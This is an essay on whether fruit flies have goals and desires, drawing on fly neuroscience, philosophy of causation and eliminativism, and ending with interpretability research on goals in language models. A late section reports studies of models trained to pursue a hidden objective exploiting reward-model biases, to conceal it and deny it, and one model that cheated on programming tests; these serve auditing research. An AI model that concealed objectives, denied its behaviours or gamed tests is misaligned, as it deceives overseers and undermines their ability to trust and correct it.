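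List and Menzies's own example is an experiment in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. Using the neurons' average firing rates, the researchers correctly predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Many sequences of spikes have the same average rate, so List and Menzies conclude that the intention caused the reach and the particular sequence did not. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because predicting a reach from average rates shows that the rates carry information about it, but doesn't show that the timing of the spikes makes no difference.

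Their verdict also depends on which situations count as similar. If the alternative to the actual pattern is no FC2 activity at all, the exact pattern also passes the second test, because without it the fly has no goal signal to follow. Silencing the FC2 neurons therefore can't settle the question, because it removes the pattern and the goal together. To settle it, biologists would have to change the pattern while keeping the goal the same.

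### Exact neurons or only the angle?

The simplified steering circuit, in which the PFL3 neurons square their input, gives a definite prediction for such an experiment. We can think of the FC2 activity in each column as an arrow. It points in that column's goal direction, and it is longer when the activity is stronger. Joining the 12 arrows end to end produces one overall arrow with a length $A$ and a direction $\theta$. If $H$ is the fly's heading, adding up the output of all 24 PFL3 neurons gives a steering signal of

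$$R - L = -4A\,\sin(60^\circ)\,\sin(H - \theta)$$

Nothing else about the FC2 pattern affects this signal. The following three patterns all have an overall arrow of length 6 pointing to 0°, so they produce the same signal when the fly is heading 30° too far to the right:

| FC2 activity | Steering signal |
|---|---|
| A smooth bump across all 12 columns, centred on 0° | −10.4 |
| Activity of 6 in the 0° column only | −10.4 |
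| Activity of 6 in each of the columns 60° to the left and right, and none at 0° | −10.4 |

The last two patterns share no active columns, but in this model they make the fly turn equally strongly towards the same goal. In a real fly, the strength of the turn would probably vary.

Researchers could test this by stimulating a real fly's neurons in three patterns and recording the course it holds under each. The first pattern would activate one small spot. The second would activate two spots, one on either side of the first, so that the overall arrow pointed the same way. The third would activate the original spot and add activity on one side, so that the arrow pointed elsewhere. If only the angle matters, the fly should hold the same course for the first two patterns and a different one for the third. If the exact neurons matter, the first two courses should differ. The fly might also treat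 the two spots as separate goals and pick one, which would show that the overall arrow leaves out something important.

Experimenters would need to record the FC2 neurons during the test, because stimulating some of them reduces activity in others. They should calculate the angle from the resulting activity rather than from where they aimed the laser.

The exact pattern of FC2 activity may matter less than the angle, though the evidence so far is weak. FC2 activity falls when the fly slows down. In some trials the activity dimmed after the scene jumped, yet the fly still returned to its old course.

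Kim objected to this whole approach because he thought a cause must produce its effect, which takes more than making a difference to it. FC2 neurons release transmitter onto PFL3 neurons, and it is hard to see what a goal could do in addition. List and Menzies answer that Kim never explained what production is. If it only means being sufficient for an effect in a wide range of conditions, too many things count as causes. For example, a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not getting pregnant, but doesn't cause it. Raatikainen (2018) argues more broadly that Kim's premises don't fit well with any systematic theory of causation. This seems a fair criticism of Kim's argument as a proof. But people who feel that only the neurons really make the fly turn probably won't change their minds until someone explains that feeling better.

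### Can anyone change a goal and leave the neurons alone?

Baumgartner thinks interventionism makes things worse for mental causes. On Woodward's original definition, X causes Y only if we could change X while holding fixed any other cause of Y that isn't on a path from X to Y. Suppose X is the fly's goal, Y is its turn, and the other cause is the neural activity the goal depends on. The goal can't change unless the activity changes, so nobody could change the goal while holding the activity fixed, and by the definition the goal doesn't cause the turn.

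This objection needs weaker premises than Kim's. It doesn't assume that neural activity is sufficient for the turn, which helps because a fly's neurons fire partly at random. It also doesn't assume that effects rarely have two sufficient causes. Suppose neuron A makes neurons B and C fire, and either can make neuron D fire. Woodward's definition can count both B and C as causes, because an experimenter could change one while holding the other fixed. The objection applies only when one candidate cause depends on the other in the way a goal depends on neurons.

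When Minnick and colleagues fixed the valence at zero in their simulation, the fly stopped approaching odours. This might seem to do what Baumgartner says is impossible, because they changed the valence directly, without first changing the neurons that normally determine it.

They could do this only because the valence is a separate number in the program. It is a later step in a chain of causes, and Kim had no objection to chains of causes. If a real fly has a valence, it presumably consists in the activity of neurons, so nobody could fix its value without intervening on any neurons. The experiment therefore doesn't answer Baumgartner.

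Woodward suggested in 2008 that a causal claim is ill-defined, rather than false, if no intervention could test it. Baumgartner points out that this doesn't help people who want the claim that desires cause actions to be true. Woodward gives a better answer in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), arguing that exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what we should hold fixed.

The drug example makes this plausible. Nobody can change whether a patient takes at least 150 milligrams while holding the exact dose fixed at 200, but that doesn't mean taking at least 150 has no effect. We normally hold other causes fixed because they might be producing the effect independently. The exact dose isn't independent of whether the dose is at least 150, and the FC2 activity isn't independent of the goal.

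Beebee says that if she had to bet on one defence of mental causes against worries about multiple realizability, she would choose Woodward's. It does seem the most promising, but it works only for someone who doesn't claim that a goal has an effect on behaviour in addition to the effect of the neurons. Kim wrote that a mental cause would have to "ride piggyback on physical causal chains", and Baumgartner is right that no experiment could detect such an additional effect.

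Woodward's reply also works only if different ways of setting the goal have the same effect. If a dose of 200 milligrams cured patients and a dose of 250 killed them, "taking at least 150 milligrams" would have no definite effect. Similarly, if two FC2 patterns with the same angle sent the fly on different courses, changing the goal to that angle would have no definite effect. The test with one spot and two spots could therefore count against Woodward's reply as well as List and Menzies's.

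### From a goal angle to a desire

There is a fairly good case that the fly's goal angle causes its turns. It can do so on Kim's view because it is a physical state with a particular function, and it does so on Woodward's view because changing it changes the fly's course.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the neurons are also a cause. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* contrasts List and Menzies with "conciliationists", who hold that a mental state and the neural state behind it both cause the effect, and that this double causation is harmless. Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, defends an account that differs in some respects from List and Menzies's. The disagreement matters little for research on the fly, because all these philosophers would expect the same results from the laser.

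These arguments can show that a less detailed description, such as one of the goal angle, identifies a real cause, but they don't yet show that the cause is a desire. The description can still be entirely about neurons. For example, "the FC2 activity points to the left of the heading" has about as much detail as is needed to explain a left turn, and it doesn't mention wanting. Someone who thinks neuroscience makes desires redundant can accept that the goal angle is a cause and describe it only in terms of the circuit.

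To show that a desire for food causes behaviour, biologists would have to change the desire and see whether the behaviour changes, as they did when they used the laser to change the goal angle. They could make a fly hungrier by, for example, withholding food, silencing the neurons that detect glucose or releasing the chemicals that hunger normally releases. If every method changed the fly's feeding, searching and use of remembered odours in the same way, how much the fly wants food would be a good candidate for a cause, whichever neurons were involved.

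Inagaki's two taste pathways work independently, so an experimenter could activate either one alone. Activating either might count as making the fly want food more, but the two would change its behaviour in different ways. If the rest of hunger divides up like this, changing "how much the fly wants food" would have no definite effect, and it would be a mistake to call that desire the cause of what the fly does.

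## Should biologists drop belief-desire terms for insects?

If hunger in flies turns out to be several independent changes, biologists could keep saying that a hungry fly wants food, or they could name the changes instead. Paul Churchland thinks neuroscience may eventually lead people to stop using the terms "belief" and "desire" altogether, for humans as well as flies.

### Belief-desire psychology as a theory

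Churchland argues that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory and could therefore be false. *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* states some of the theory's laws, including that if someone wants something, believes a certain action would bring it about and is able to take that action, she will take it unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another strategy.

Churchland complains that belief-desire psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or how animals learn, and that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. He adds that it has no clear connection to the rest of biology. He admits that these failings show only that elimination is a serious possibility.

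He adds that people once explained storms by the anger of the wind and the fury of the sea, and only in the last two or three thousand years restricted such explanations to "the higher animals". Dropping them for flies would continue this trend, but the trend is weak evidence about flies, because biologists have found a signal in the fly that plays part of the role of a goal, while nobody found anything in the wind that played the role of anger.

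Churchland also compares the laws of belief and desire to those of physics. Physical laws relate numbers, such as a mass and a force, while belief-desire laws relate propositions, the things that people believe or want to be true. By this comparison, the fly's goal direction belongs with the physical quantities, because it is an angle that the steering equation relates to another angle, the heading. Saying that a fly has a goal of 30° to the left looks more like saying that an object has a mass of two kilograms than like saying that an animal wants there to be food.

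A standard functionalist defence against Churchland is that a desire is whatever state has the right causes and effects, so discoveries about neurons can't show that there are no desires. Churchland replies that an alchemist could have defended the spirit of mercury in the same way, by saying that matter is "ensouled by mercury" if it shines and melts when heated. Plenty of matter does both, so no discovery in chemistry could have shown that the spirit didn't exist.

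Biologists should be wary of using belief-desire terms merely to redescribe behaviour. If "the fly wants food" means only that it walks more, sleeps less and accepts weaker sugar, the claim is true of any starved fly that does these things, however its brain works. The claim is more informative if it implies that these changes have a common cause, or that they depend on what the fly has learned about where food is.

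### Are the fly's states separate enough?

Replacing a theory doesn't always mean that the things it described don't exist. Copernicus replaced Ptolemy's badly mistaken theory of the planets, but he didn't show that planets don't exist. Chemists, however, concluded that nothing matched phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, know of no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart. They suggest checking whether the new theory contains anything that could be identified with beliefs, and they specify what properties it would need.

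Their condition is that beliefs and desires are separate states, each with its own content, and that one can be active while another does nothing. Suppose Alice goes to her office, wanting both to send some emails and to talk to her assistant. Either desire could have made her go, and common sense assumes there is a fact about which one did, or whether both did.

To show how a system could fail this condition, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small artificial network to judge 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four units in the middle and one output unit. After training, every judgement drew on many of the same connections, so it made no sense to ask whether the network had used its information about dogs' fur when it judged a statement about fish. A second network, trained on the same statements plus one more, had different connection strengths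 throughout. They conclude that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, but they don't argue that it does.

The fly's goal signal meets much of the condition. FC2 activity can stay the same while the heading signal changes, biologists can state its content as a direction, and shifting it changes the fly's course. But Ramsey and colleagues also deny that a temporary pattern of activity can be a belief, because people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. FC2 activity weakens when the fly slows down, so a lasting goal would probably have to be stored elsewhere, perhaps in synapses that nobody has measured.

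A fly's memories of odours last, and they seem fairly separate. Each odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells. If two odours each activated 10% of them independently, only a tenth of the cells that responded to one would respond to the other. A biologist could then, in principle, reverse one memory and leave most of the other intact. Similar odours overlap more, so their memories would be harder to separate. Even so, the fly's memories are much more separate than those in a network where nearly every connection helps to store every statement.

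Biologists could put a fly in Alice's position by giving it two reasons to turn left, for example by teaching it that vinegar lies to the left and a hot area lies to the right. If the fly still turned left with either memory silenced on its own, they could record from both to see which was active during an ordinary turn. The condition would fail if the two memories had merged into a single tendency to go left.

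### A fly without a central controller

The condition concerns how an animal stores information, so a fly could meet it even if control of its muscles were spread across the whole nervous system. The BANC connectome suggests that control is widely spread. To measure this, Bates, Phelps and colleagues simulated a steady signal in one group of neurons and calculated how strongly it would reach every other neuron. They weighted each connection by its share of the receiving neuron's synapses. The score ignores whether a connection excites or inhibits, and they warn that it cannot replace experiments.

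Most muscles and glands turned out to be influenced most strongly by sense organs in the same part of the body. For example, sensory neurons in the pharynx have the most influence on its motor neurons. Swallowing changes what those sensory neurons detect, which completes a loop.

Descending and ascending neurons link these local loops. The team sorted these neurons into 17 clusters and tentatively matched 13 of the clusters to activities such as walking, feeding and responding to threats, although biologists already knew the functions of only 9.3% of the cells. Some clusters can override others. For example, DNp38, a neuron in the threat cluster, could stiffen the legs by contracting opposing muscles. It can also suppress DNg100, which makes even a headless fly walk. The team compares this arrangement to a robot design in which simple modules work on their own and higher ones can recruit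 or suppress them.

The regions for learning and navigation seem to have a supervisory role. When the team divided the brain and nerve cord into 13 networks, ten had above-median influence on at least one group of muscles or glands. The exceptions were the central complex and the two olfactory networks, which include most of the mushroom body. One mushroom body output neuron probably learns to respond to odours that the fly associates with safety, and can inhibit a descending neuron that makes the fly back away. Rachel Wilson, one of the project's leaders, told The Transmitter that it is "kind of a mystery" how such regions affect behaviour so much through weak connections.

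The laser experiments on FC2 neurons suggest that a low influence score can be misleading. The central complex has little direct influence on the legs, but moving the goal signal within it reversed the direction in which the fly walked. Local circuits can produce the steps while a weak signal determines their direction.

BANC is therefore evidence against a central controller that issues every command, but belief-desire explanation doesn't need one. It attributes the desire to the fly, which implies nothing about where the commands come from. A person who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away by a spinal reflex, and we don't conclude from this that she has no beliefs.

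Belief-desire explanation needs some unity in what the animal does. If a fly learned that a place was dangerous and avoided it on foot but flew straight into it, we would have good reason to doubt that the fly as a whole believed anything about the place. The wiring suggests that this unity is partial. The ascending and descending neurons that the mushroom body influences most strongly are mainly those for walking and for steering on foot or in flight. Beliefs and desires might therefore help explain where a fly goes but not how it swallows.

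### Do biologists need psychology to study circuits?

Many philosophers agree with Fodor (1974) that psychology need not reduce to a more basic science, and think it can keep its own terms whatever neuroscience discovers. *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (Millikan 1999) gives a simple example of reduction. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemists explain this by identifying baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide.

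The fly's goal direction may be fairly close to the example of baking soda, because biologists can identify it with a relation between FC2 activity and the heading signal. That would make the term "goal direction" less independent of neuroscience than Fodor expected, but it wouldn't eliminate the term, just as identifying baking soda with sodium bicarbonate didn't stop cooks from using the term "baking soda".

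Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), make a more practical case for psychology. They argue that biologists usually need to analyse a behaviour carefully before they can understand the circuits behind it. Their best example is how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that an animal could locate a sound from the tiny difference in when it reaches each ear. Fibres from each ear would delay the signals by different amounts, and each neuron in a row would respond most when signals from both ears arrived together. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, so the signals would coincide at a neuron whose fibre from the left ear adds enough extra delay to make up the difference. The neuron that responded most would then indicate where the sound came from.

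Biologists looked for these delays and coincidence detectors in owls and largely confirmed the model. They later found that gerbils solve the same problem differently. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have understood the owl's circuit from recordings and anatomy alone.

This example supports studying behaviour first, but it gives little support to belief-desire terms, because Jeffress's model is about time differences and includes nothing about what the owl wants. Another of their examples comes closer. People with Parkinson's disease move slowly because they lose dopamine, and behavioural tests suggested that they have less implicit motivation to move fast, because they weigh effort against accuracy differently. Biologists then found neurons in mice whose activity varied with the vigour of movement, and suppressing those neurons made movement less vigorous. The term "motivation"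 was useful here, but it meant a particular way of weighing effort against accuracy.

Biologists don't always need to start with behaviour either. Before anyone had studied what DNb08 neurons do, Pugliese and colleagues predicted from a connectome that these neurons would make a fly's legs move rhythmically.

Fodor didn't think that every organism has a psychology. In a 1986 paper on why single-celled paramecia don't have mental representations, he argued that an organism needs them only if it can respond to properties that appear in no scientific law, such as being a crumpled shirt. People can do this, but paramecia respond only to properties that appear in scientific laws, such as light intensity.

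It is hard to say which side of this line a fly is on. Wind direction and odour concentration are lawful properties, but "being the smell that came before the heat" is not obviously one. A sceptic could answer that the fly responds lawfully to certain molecules and that heat has changed its synapses. But a sufficiently detailed account of a person's brain might explain away her response to the crumpled shirt too. Fodor's line therefore doesn't help much in deciding whether to drop the terms for insects.

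### What happened to "drive"

Biologists have already revised this vocabulary once. In 1950 Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of natural animal behaviour, compared motivation to water collecting in a tank. In his model, each kind of behaviour had its own store of energy, which built up over time. A suitable stimulus opened a valve, and performing the behaviour drained the tank. If the tank became full enough, the behaviour could occur without a stimulus. Lorenz had watched a captive starling go through the motions of catching flies when there were none.

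Work on blowflies in the 1950s fitted poorly with the idea that eating uses up a store of energy for eating. Vincent Dethier and Dietrich Bodenstein cut a nerve that carries signals from a blowfly's gut to its brain, and the flies kept eating until they were hugely swollen. If eating did use up such a store, they should have stopped. Flies apparently stop because the gut signals that it is full, which doesn't require a store to run down.

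Researchers stopped thinking of a drive as stored energy, but they kept the word "drive". In 2016 Stephen Zhang, Dragana Rogulja and Michael Crickmore reported that a male fruit fly's mating drive falls with each mating and then gradually recovers, along with the activity of certain dopamine neurons. Their dopamine acts on the P1 neurons, which also receive signals about females, so the male's state and the presence of a female combine there to start courtship.

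Much of this resembles Lorenz's account of drive, since something runs down with use, builds up again and combines with a stimulus. But "drive" now refers to a state whose neural basis biologists can measure and change. Biologists also still use "hunger", although they have found that it affects taste through separate pathways. Bates and colleagues still write of "reproductive drives" when describing how the reproduction cluster influences other organs.

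This history suggests that a psychological word can outlast the theory that came with it. It doesn't show that flies have desires, because an animal can act on a drive without representing any outcome.

### Does a fly literally wish?

*Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* defines a goal angle as the direction in which an animal "wishes to progress forward", but in the analysis the goal is the fly's average heading during a stretch of steady walking. Removing the word "wishes" would not change any of the calculations.

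When Mussells Pires and colleagues used a laser to set the goal, flies walked forward faster once they were facing the predicted direction. This suggests that FC2 activity indicates a direction to travel in, not just one to face. The team uses "goal" both for a bat flying to a particular tree and for a dung beetle keeping to an arbitrary bearing, so a goal in their sense need not be a place or something the animal needs.

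The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that we should usually take biologists literally when they say that flies decide or that neurons prefer something, even though the natural reading of a word like "wishes" is metaphorical. One of her reasons is that scientists often extend a word to a new species because a mathematical model of the original species also fits the new one. In a standard model of human decisions, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so harder choices take longer and produce more errors. Flies choosing between two strengths of an odour show the same pattern. Figdor concludes that "decide" means the same thing in both cases, and that human decisions shouldn't set the standard for all the others.

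Figdor's argument is serious, but it depends on how much of the meaning of "decide" the model captures. Much the same mathematics describes a speck of dust drifting in water until it hits a wall, and nobody thinks the dust decides. Figdor can reply that only the fly's model is about evidence and choices. That seems fair for "decide", since the flies use information about odours to choose between options.

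Her argument is much weaker for "wish". The fly's steering shares its equation with a servomechanism, and engineers don't say that servomechanisms wish. A shared model of wishing would need to include how the value of an outcome changes what an animal does.

Figdor's view also conflicts with that of Krakauer and colleagues, who object to attributing to single neurons psychological properties that make sense only for whole animals. Their example is "mirror neurons", which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another monkey do the same. Some researchers concluded that these neurons understand the other monkey's intention, without testing separately whether the watching monkey understood anything. Mussells Pires and colleagues avoid this mistake by attributing the wish to the fly. Saying that FC2 neurons want to go left would be the same mistake, unless Figdor is right that neurons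 can literally have preferences.

### Four policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* defines the view as the denial of "some or all" of the mental states that common sense recognises, so someone could deny that insects have beliefs and desires while accepting that people do. Biologists could also keep the terms but change their meanings.

| Policy | What it predicts about fly research |
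|---|---|
| Drop beliefs and desires for all animals | The states that best explain behaviour will cut across belief and desire, in flies and later in people |
| Drop them for insects only | Apparent wants will turn out to be separate set points and reflexes that ignore changes in an outcome's value |
| Revise them | Researchers will keep finding states that do part of the job of a belief or desire, such as a goal angle or a mating drive |
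| Keep them as they are | One state of wanting food will guide many actions and combine with whatever the fly has learned |

Fly research alone can't establish the first policy. If every state in the fly cut across belief and desire, people might still have both.

The second and fourth policies lead to different predictions about a fly that learns the directions of two odours and then learns elsewhere that one of them means heat. Keeping the terms implies that the fly would stop following that odour but not the other, while dropping them for insects implies that it would keep following both. A single failure to stop wouldn't be enough to decide between the policies, because the fly might have forgotten the odour or never connected the two lessons. Repeated failures in flies shown to remember both lessons would be strong evidence for dropping the terms.

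Revising the terms has the best support at the moment. Biologists have kept "goal" and "drive" after studying the circuits, though with narrower meanings than in everyday speech. But revision is also the easiest policy to defend, since almost any discovery can count as a partial match. Churchland's alchemist, for example, could have kept revising "mercury" indefinitely. To avoid this, biologists would have to say in advance which findings would make them give up a term. For "goal", one such finding would be that two FC2 patterns pointing the same way reliably sent a fly in different directions.

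Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, argue that "folk psychology", the usual name for belief-desire theory, is ambiguous. Revised terms could have a similar problem. A reader who sees "goal" in a paper about flies may assume the everyday meaning and think the fly pictures the food it is after. Biologists can prevent most of this confusion by giving the measurement along with the word, as Mussells Pires and colleagues did for the goal angle. "Wishes" and "wants" are harder to justify in a research paper until someone gives them a measurement too.

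## What does the fly case show about finding goals in artificial networks?

People who study artificial neural networks also talk about goals, and they can measure far more than biologists can. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, much like synaptic strengths. Its activations are the units' outputs on a particular text. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every weight and activation, change one of them, and run the same text again from the same state.

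Nobody can do this with a fly. A connectome lacks synaptic strengths, most of the brain's chemistry and all of its activity, and no fly repeats a trial exactly. When Mussells Pires and colleagues separated the goal signal from the heading signal, their main analysis used 31 trials, whereas one of the language-model experiments below used 8,640 lines of verse.

Interpretability researchers try to explain what artificial networks do in terms people can understand, often by examining their internals. Finding a network's goals has turned out to be hard, even though researchers can record every weight and activation. Some of the reasons also apply to flies, which suggests that missing data isn't the main obstacle to finding a fly's goals.

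### What full access leaves open

The philosopher Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should try to read a system's attitudes, such as its beliefs and desires, from its internal workings. He calls this project propositional interpretability. Its most ambitious form would be "thought logging", in which one program keeps a running list of another's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move would probably win, then the goal of making that move.

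Chalmers takes the problem from David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined having every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out what Karl believes and desires. Researchers have nearly all the equivalent facts about an artificial network, though nobody has them about a person. They still need a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Most such theories rely on the information a state carries, how the system uses the state, or both, and Chalmers thinks none is close to complete.

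A list of the concepts active in a network wouldn't be enough to identify its goals. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the whole proposition wouldn't be enough either, because believing that a war has started is very different from aiming to start one. The fly has a simpler version of this problem, since FC2 activity could indicate where the odour's edge was, where the fly is going, or both.

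Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that researchers also have to decide which parts to look at. Single units often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to break the activations into "features", patterns that ideally each respond to one recognisable thing. One feature may split into several, depending on the researchers' choices. Some researchers take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features, but Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct division. That seems right for the fly too, since how much detail we need depends on what we want to explain.

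They also point out that "feature" sometimes means a pattern inside the network and sometimes the thing that pattern represents. Confusing the two would lead to mistakes about the fly, because FC2 activity at the same site stands for different directions in different flies.

### A planned rhyme

Some of the best evidence that a language model can aim at something in advance comes from how one writes rhyming poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The model could have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, or chosen it first and written towards it.

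To find out, the team built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and traced which of them contributed to the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The team then suppressed those features and added one for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the final word, but only when they did it at the line break.

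They also added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. The earlier words in the line changed to suit it. In one poem about moonlight, a line about a peaceful night became one about a meadow so it could end in "green". This resembles the FC2 stimulation experiment, in which flies turned whichever way would bring them to the new direction.

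Generalising quickly would be risky because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. (Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study.) They say a model plans only if an internal state causes it both to produce a particular later word or idea and to write a context that suits that word or idea. They tested Qwen-3, a family of open models, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that has already selected "accountant" should write "an" next, not "a". Only the models with 14 billion weights or more did this reliably, and changing the features for the planned word changed which article the model wrote.

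The same models did worse with couplets. In the larger models, altering the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the second line end with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. The models therefore retained the rhyme but did little to fit the earlier words to it. Planning improved with size, and today's leading models are probably much larger, so this is weak evidence about them.

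### An objective that researchers put there

A planned rhyme lasts for one line, but Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a more general objective and tested whether other people could find it. Chatbot developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Marks's team first trained their model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. The team then trained it to act on some of these biases, but not others, and penalised it for mentioning them.

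The model also began to act on biases it had never been trained to act on. For example, after writing a poem, it added a verse about the task itself. This is good evidence that it had learned something more general than a list of habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of four teams who didn't know the objective found it.

Lindsey and colleagues later found features in this model that were related to the biases. Suppressing them cut the chance of starting the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, the model had usually added advice to vote or to call the emergency services, and suppressing the features nearly stopped this. But the model had been trained to add chocolate to recipes, and most of the push towards "chocolate" came directly from features for cooking, not through the bias-related features. The same model therefore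 had something like a general aim and something like a reflex, and nobody could have distinguished the two by looking at a single recipe.

Reading a model's internals isn't always the best way to find hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny having it. They then had an AI agent investigate each model and make ten guesses at the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped with some models and hurt with others, and none matched the best prompting tools overall.

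This result partly reflects how the agent used its tools. For one model that cheated on programming tests, a tool correctly found features for programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Also, many of the 14 behaviours are habits rather than goals, so finding them is a different task from finding an objective.

### Checks that worked in the fly

Biologists separated the fly's goal from its heading by moving the scene while the goal stayed the same. Lindsey and colleagues ran a partly equivalent test on the model with the hidden objective. They gave it 100 short questions or statements in chat format, and one of the bias features was active every time, whatever the topic. When they gave it the same sentences without the chat format, the feature was active once. But a feature that only marked the text as a chat would behave the same way, so researchers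 also need to change the supposed goal while keeping nearly everything else the same. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, did this for rhyme with pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each.

The FC2 experiments also show the value of setting a supposed goal directly. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple decoders to predict the coming rhyme from a language model's activations at the line break, which worked in the larger models of all three families they tested. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Google's Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme. The others still took their rhyme from the last word of the first line, although the information was also available at the line break. Ma and Rui report that *What's the plan?* (2026) used a different intervention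 and also found that most open models of up to about 30 billion weights rely on the last word.

An intervention can also change behaviour without setting a new goal. Jacopin injected the feature for a rhyme word such as "around" at the line break in much smaller models. In one of them, 703 of 720 lines then began with the injected word, as in "Around the beach he soon found out," but the rhyme at the end hardly changed. The injection determined the next word and had little further effect, as if the laser had made flies twitch to the left without giving them a new course. Jacopin then replaced the model's entire state at the line break, without relying on any features, and the rhyme still rarely changed.

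| Model | Did researchers find the coming rhyme at the line break? | What happened when they changed the model there? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, in about half the poems | The line ended in the new word 70% of the time |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Up to 63% of lines took the new rhyme |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost no lines took the new rhyme |
| Gemma 2 2B | Not with the features tested | 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 when nothing was changed |

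The 63% comes from only five pairs of poems, so the true figure could be quite different. Jacopin doesn't claim to refute the Haiku result, since his models were far smaller and he found features in a different way.

Mistakes can be informative too, as when a fly's stored direction explained why it walked the wrong way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model moved through a grid towards a goal square, and the team trained a decoder to read a map of the grid from its activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The team concludes that many failures came from an imprecise map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

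That may be so, but even a wrong map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal. Chance should help most on nearly open grids, where the figure was 88%, and least in mazes, where it was 37%. A fairer test would compare the decoded map with maps in which the goal had been shifted at random by the same distance.

Scrambling a network helps show which results depend on what it has learned. In Jacopin's strongest test on Gemma 2 2B, injecting a feature just before the rhyme word made the chosen word about ten million times more likely. When he gave the network random weights or shuffled its trained ones, the increase was at most 99-fold. But injecting *random* features into the trained network also had its largest effect just before the output. So the size of the effect depended on the rhyme feature, while its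 location mostly reflected where any intervention works best. Fly researchers have a similar problem when a shuffled connectome fails only because the odour signal never arrives.

The digital sphinx, which walked like a fly using a worm's wiring, is the clearest reason to be cautious about trained decoders. Arghal and colleagues' decoder correctly identified up to 76% of the squares on a grid from a model's activations, while a simpler one that could only take weighted sums of the activations identified 39%. The model may store its map in a complicated form, or the better decoder may have worked out part of the map itself. When the team decoded planned moves instead, a larger decoder did no better overall than a medium-sized one, which counts against the decoder solving the maze itself. This isn't conclusive, because a larger decoder can also do worse when it has too little training data.

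More worryingly, the model's moves didn't change when the team altered single layers at the positions where they had read the map. They changed only when the team altered every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. It would be useful to train the same decoder on a copy of the model with random weights. If the decoder still produced a good map, the map would be poor evidence of anything the model had learned.

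### Where the comparison breaks down

A fly's circuits have evolved functions, which some philosophers use to say what the circuits represent. A language model has a training history instead, and Chalmers notes that theories based on function can appeal to learning as well as evolution. But most of that training consists of predicting text that people wrote, so the function of a "rabbit" feature might be only to predict the word "rabbit".

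A signal's role is also easier to identify in the fly, because the heading and the goal are in different cell types. Hanna and Ameisen found that their planning features seem to represent a word whether or not the model is planning to write it. A feature for "accountant" may therefore be active both when the model reads about an accountant and when it is about to mention one. Biologists can roughly label FC2 a goal once and for all, but researchers have to check how the model is using a feature like this each time.

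A language model may still use only a few components for some of the relevant computation. Ma and Rui traced most of Gemma's rhyme signal to five attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one token to another. Changing what those five heads passed from the rhyme word to the line break had about 90% as much effect as replacing the model's whole state at the line break. But a rhyme is a very simple target, and we have no reason to expect a broad objective to be as easy to locate.

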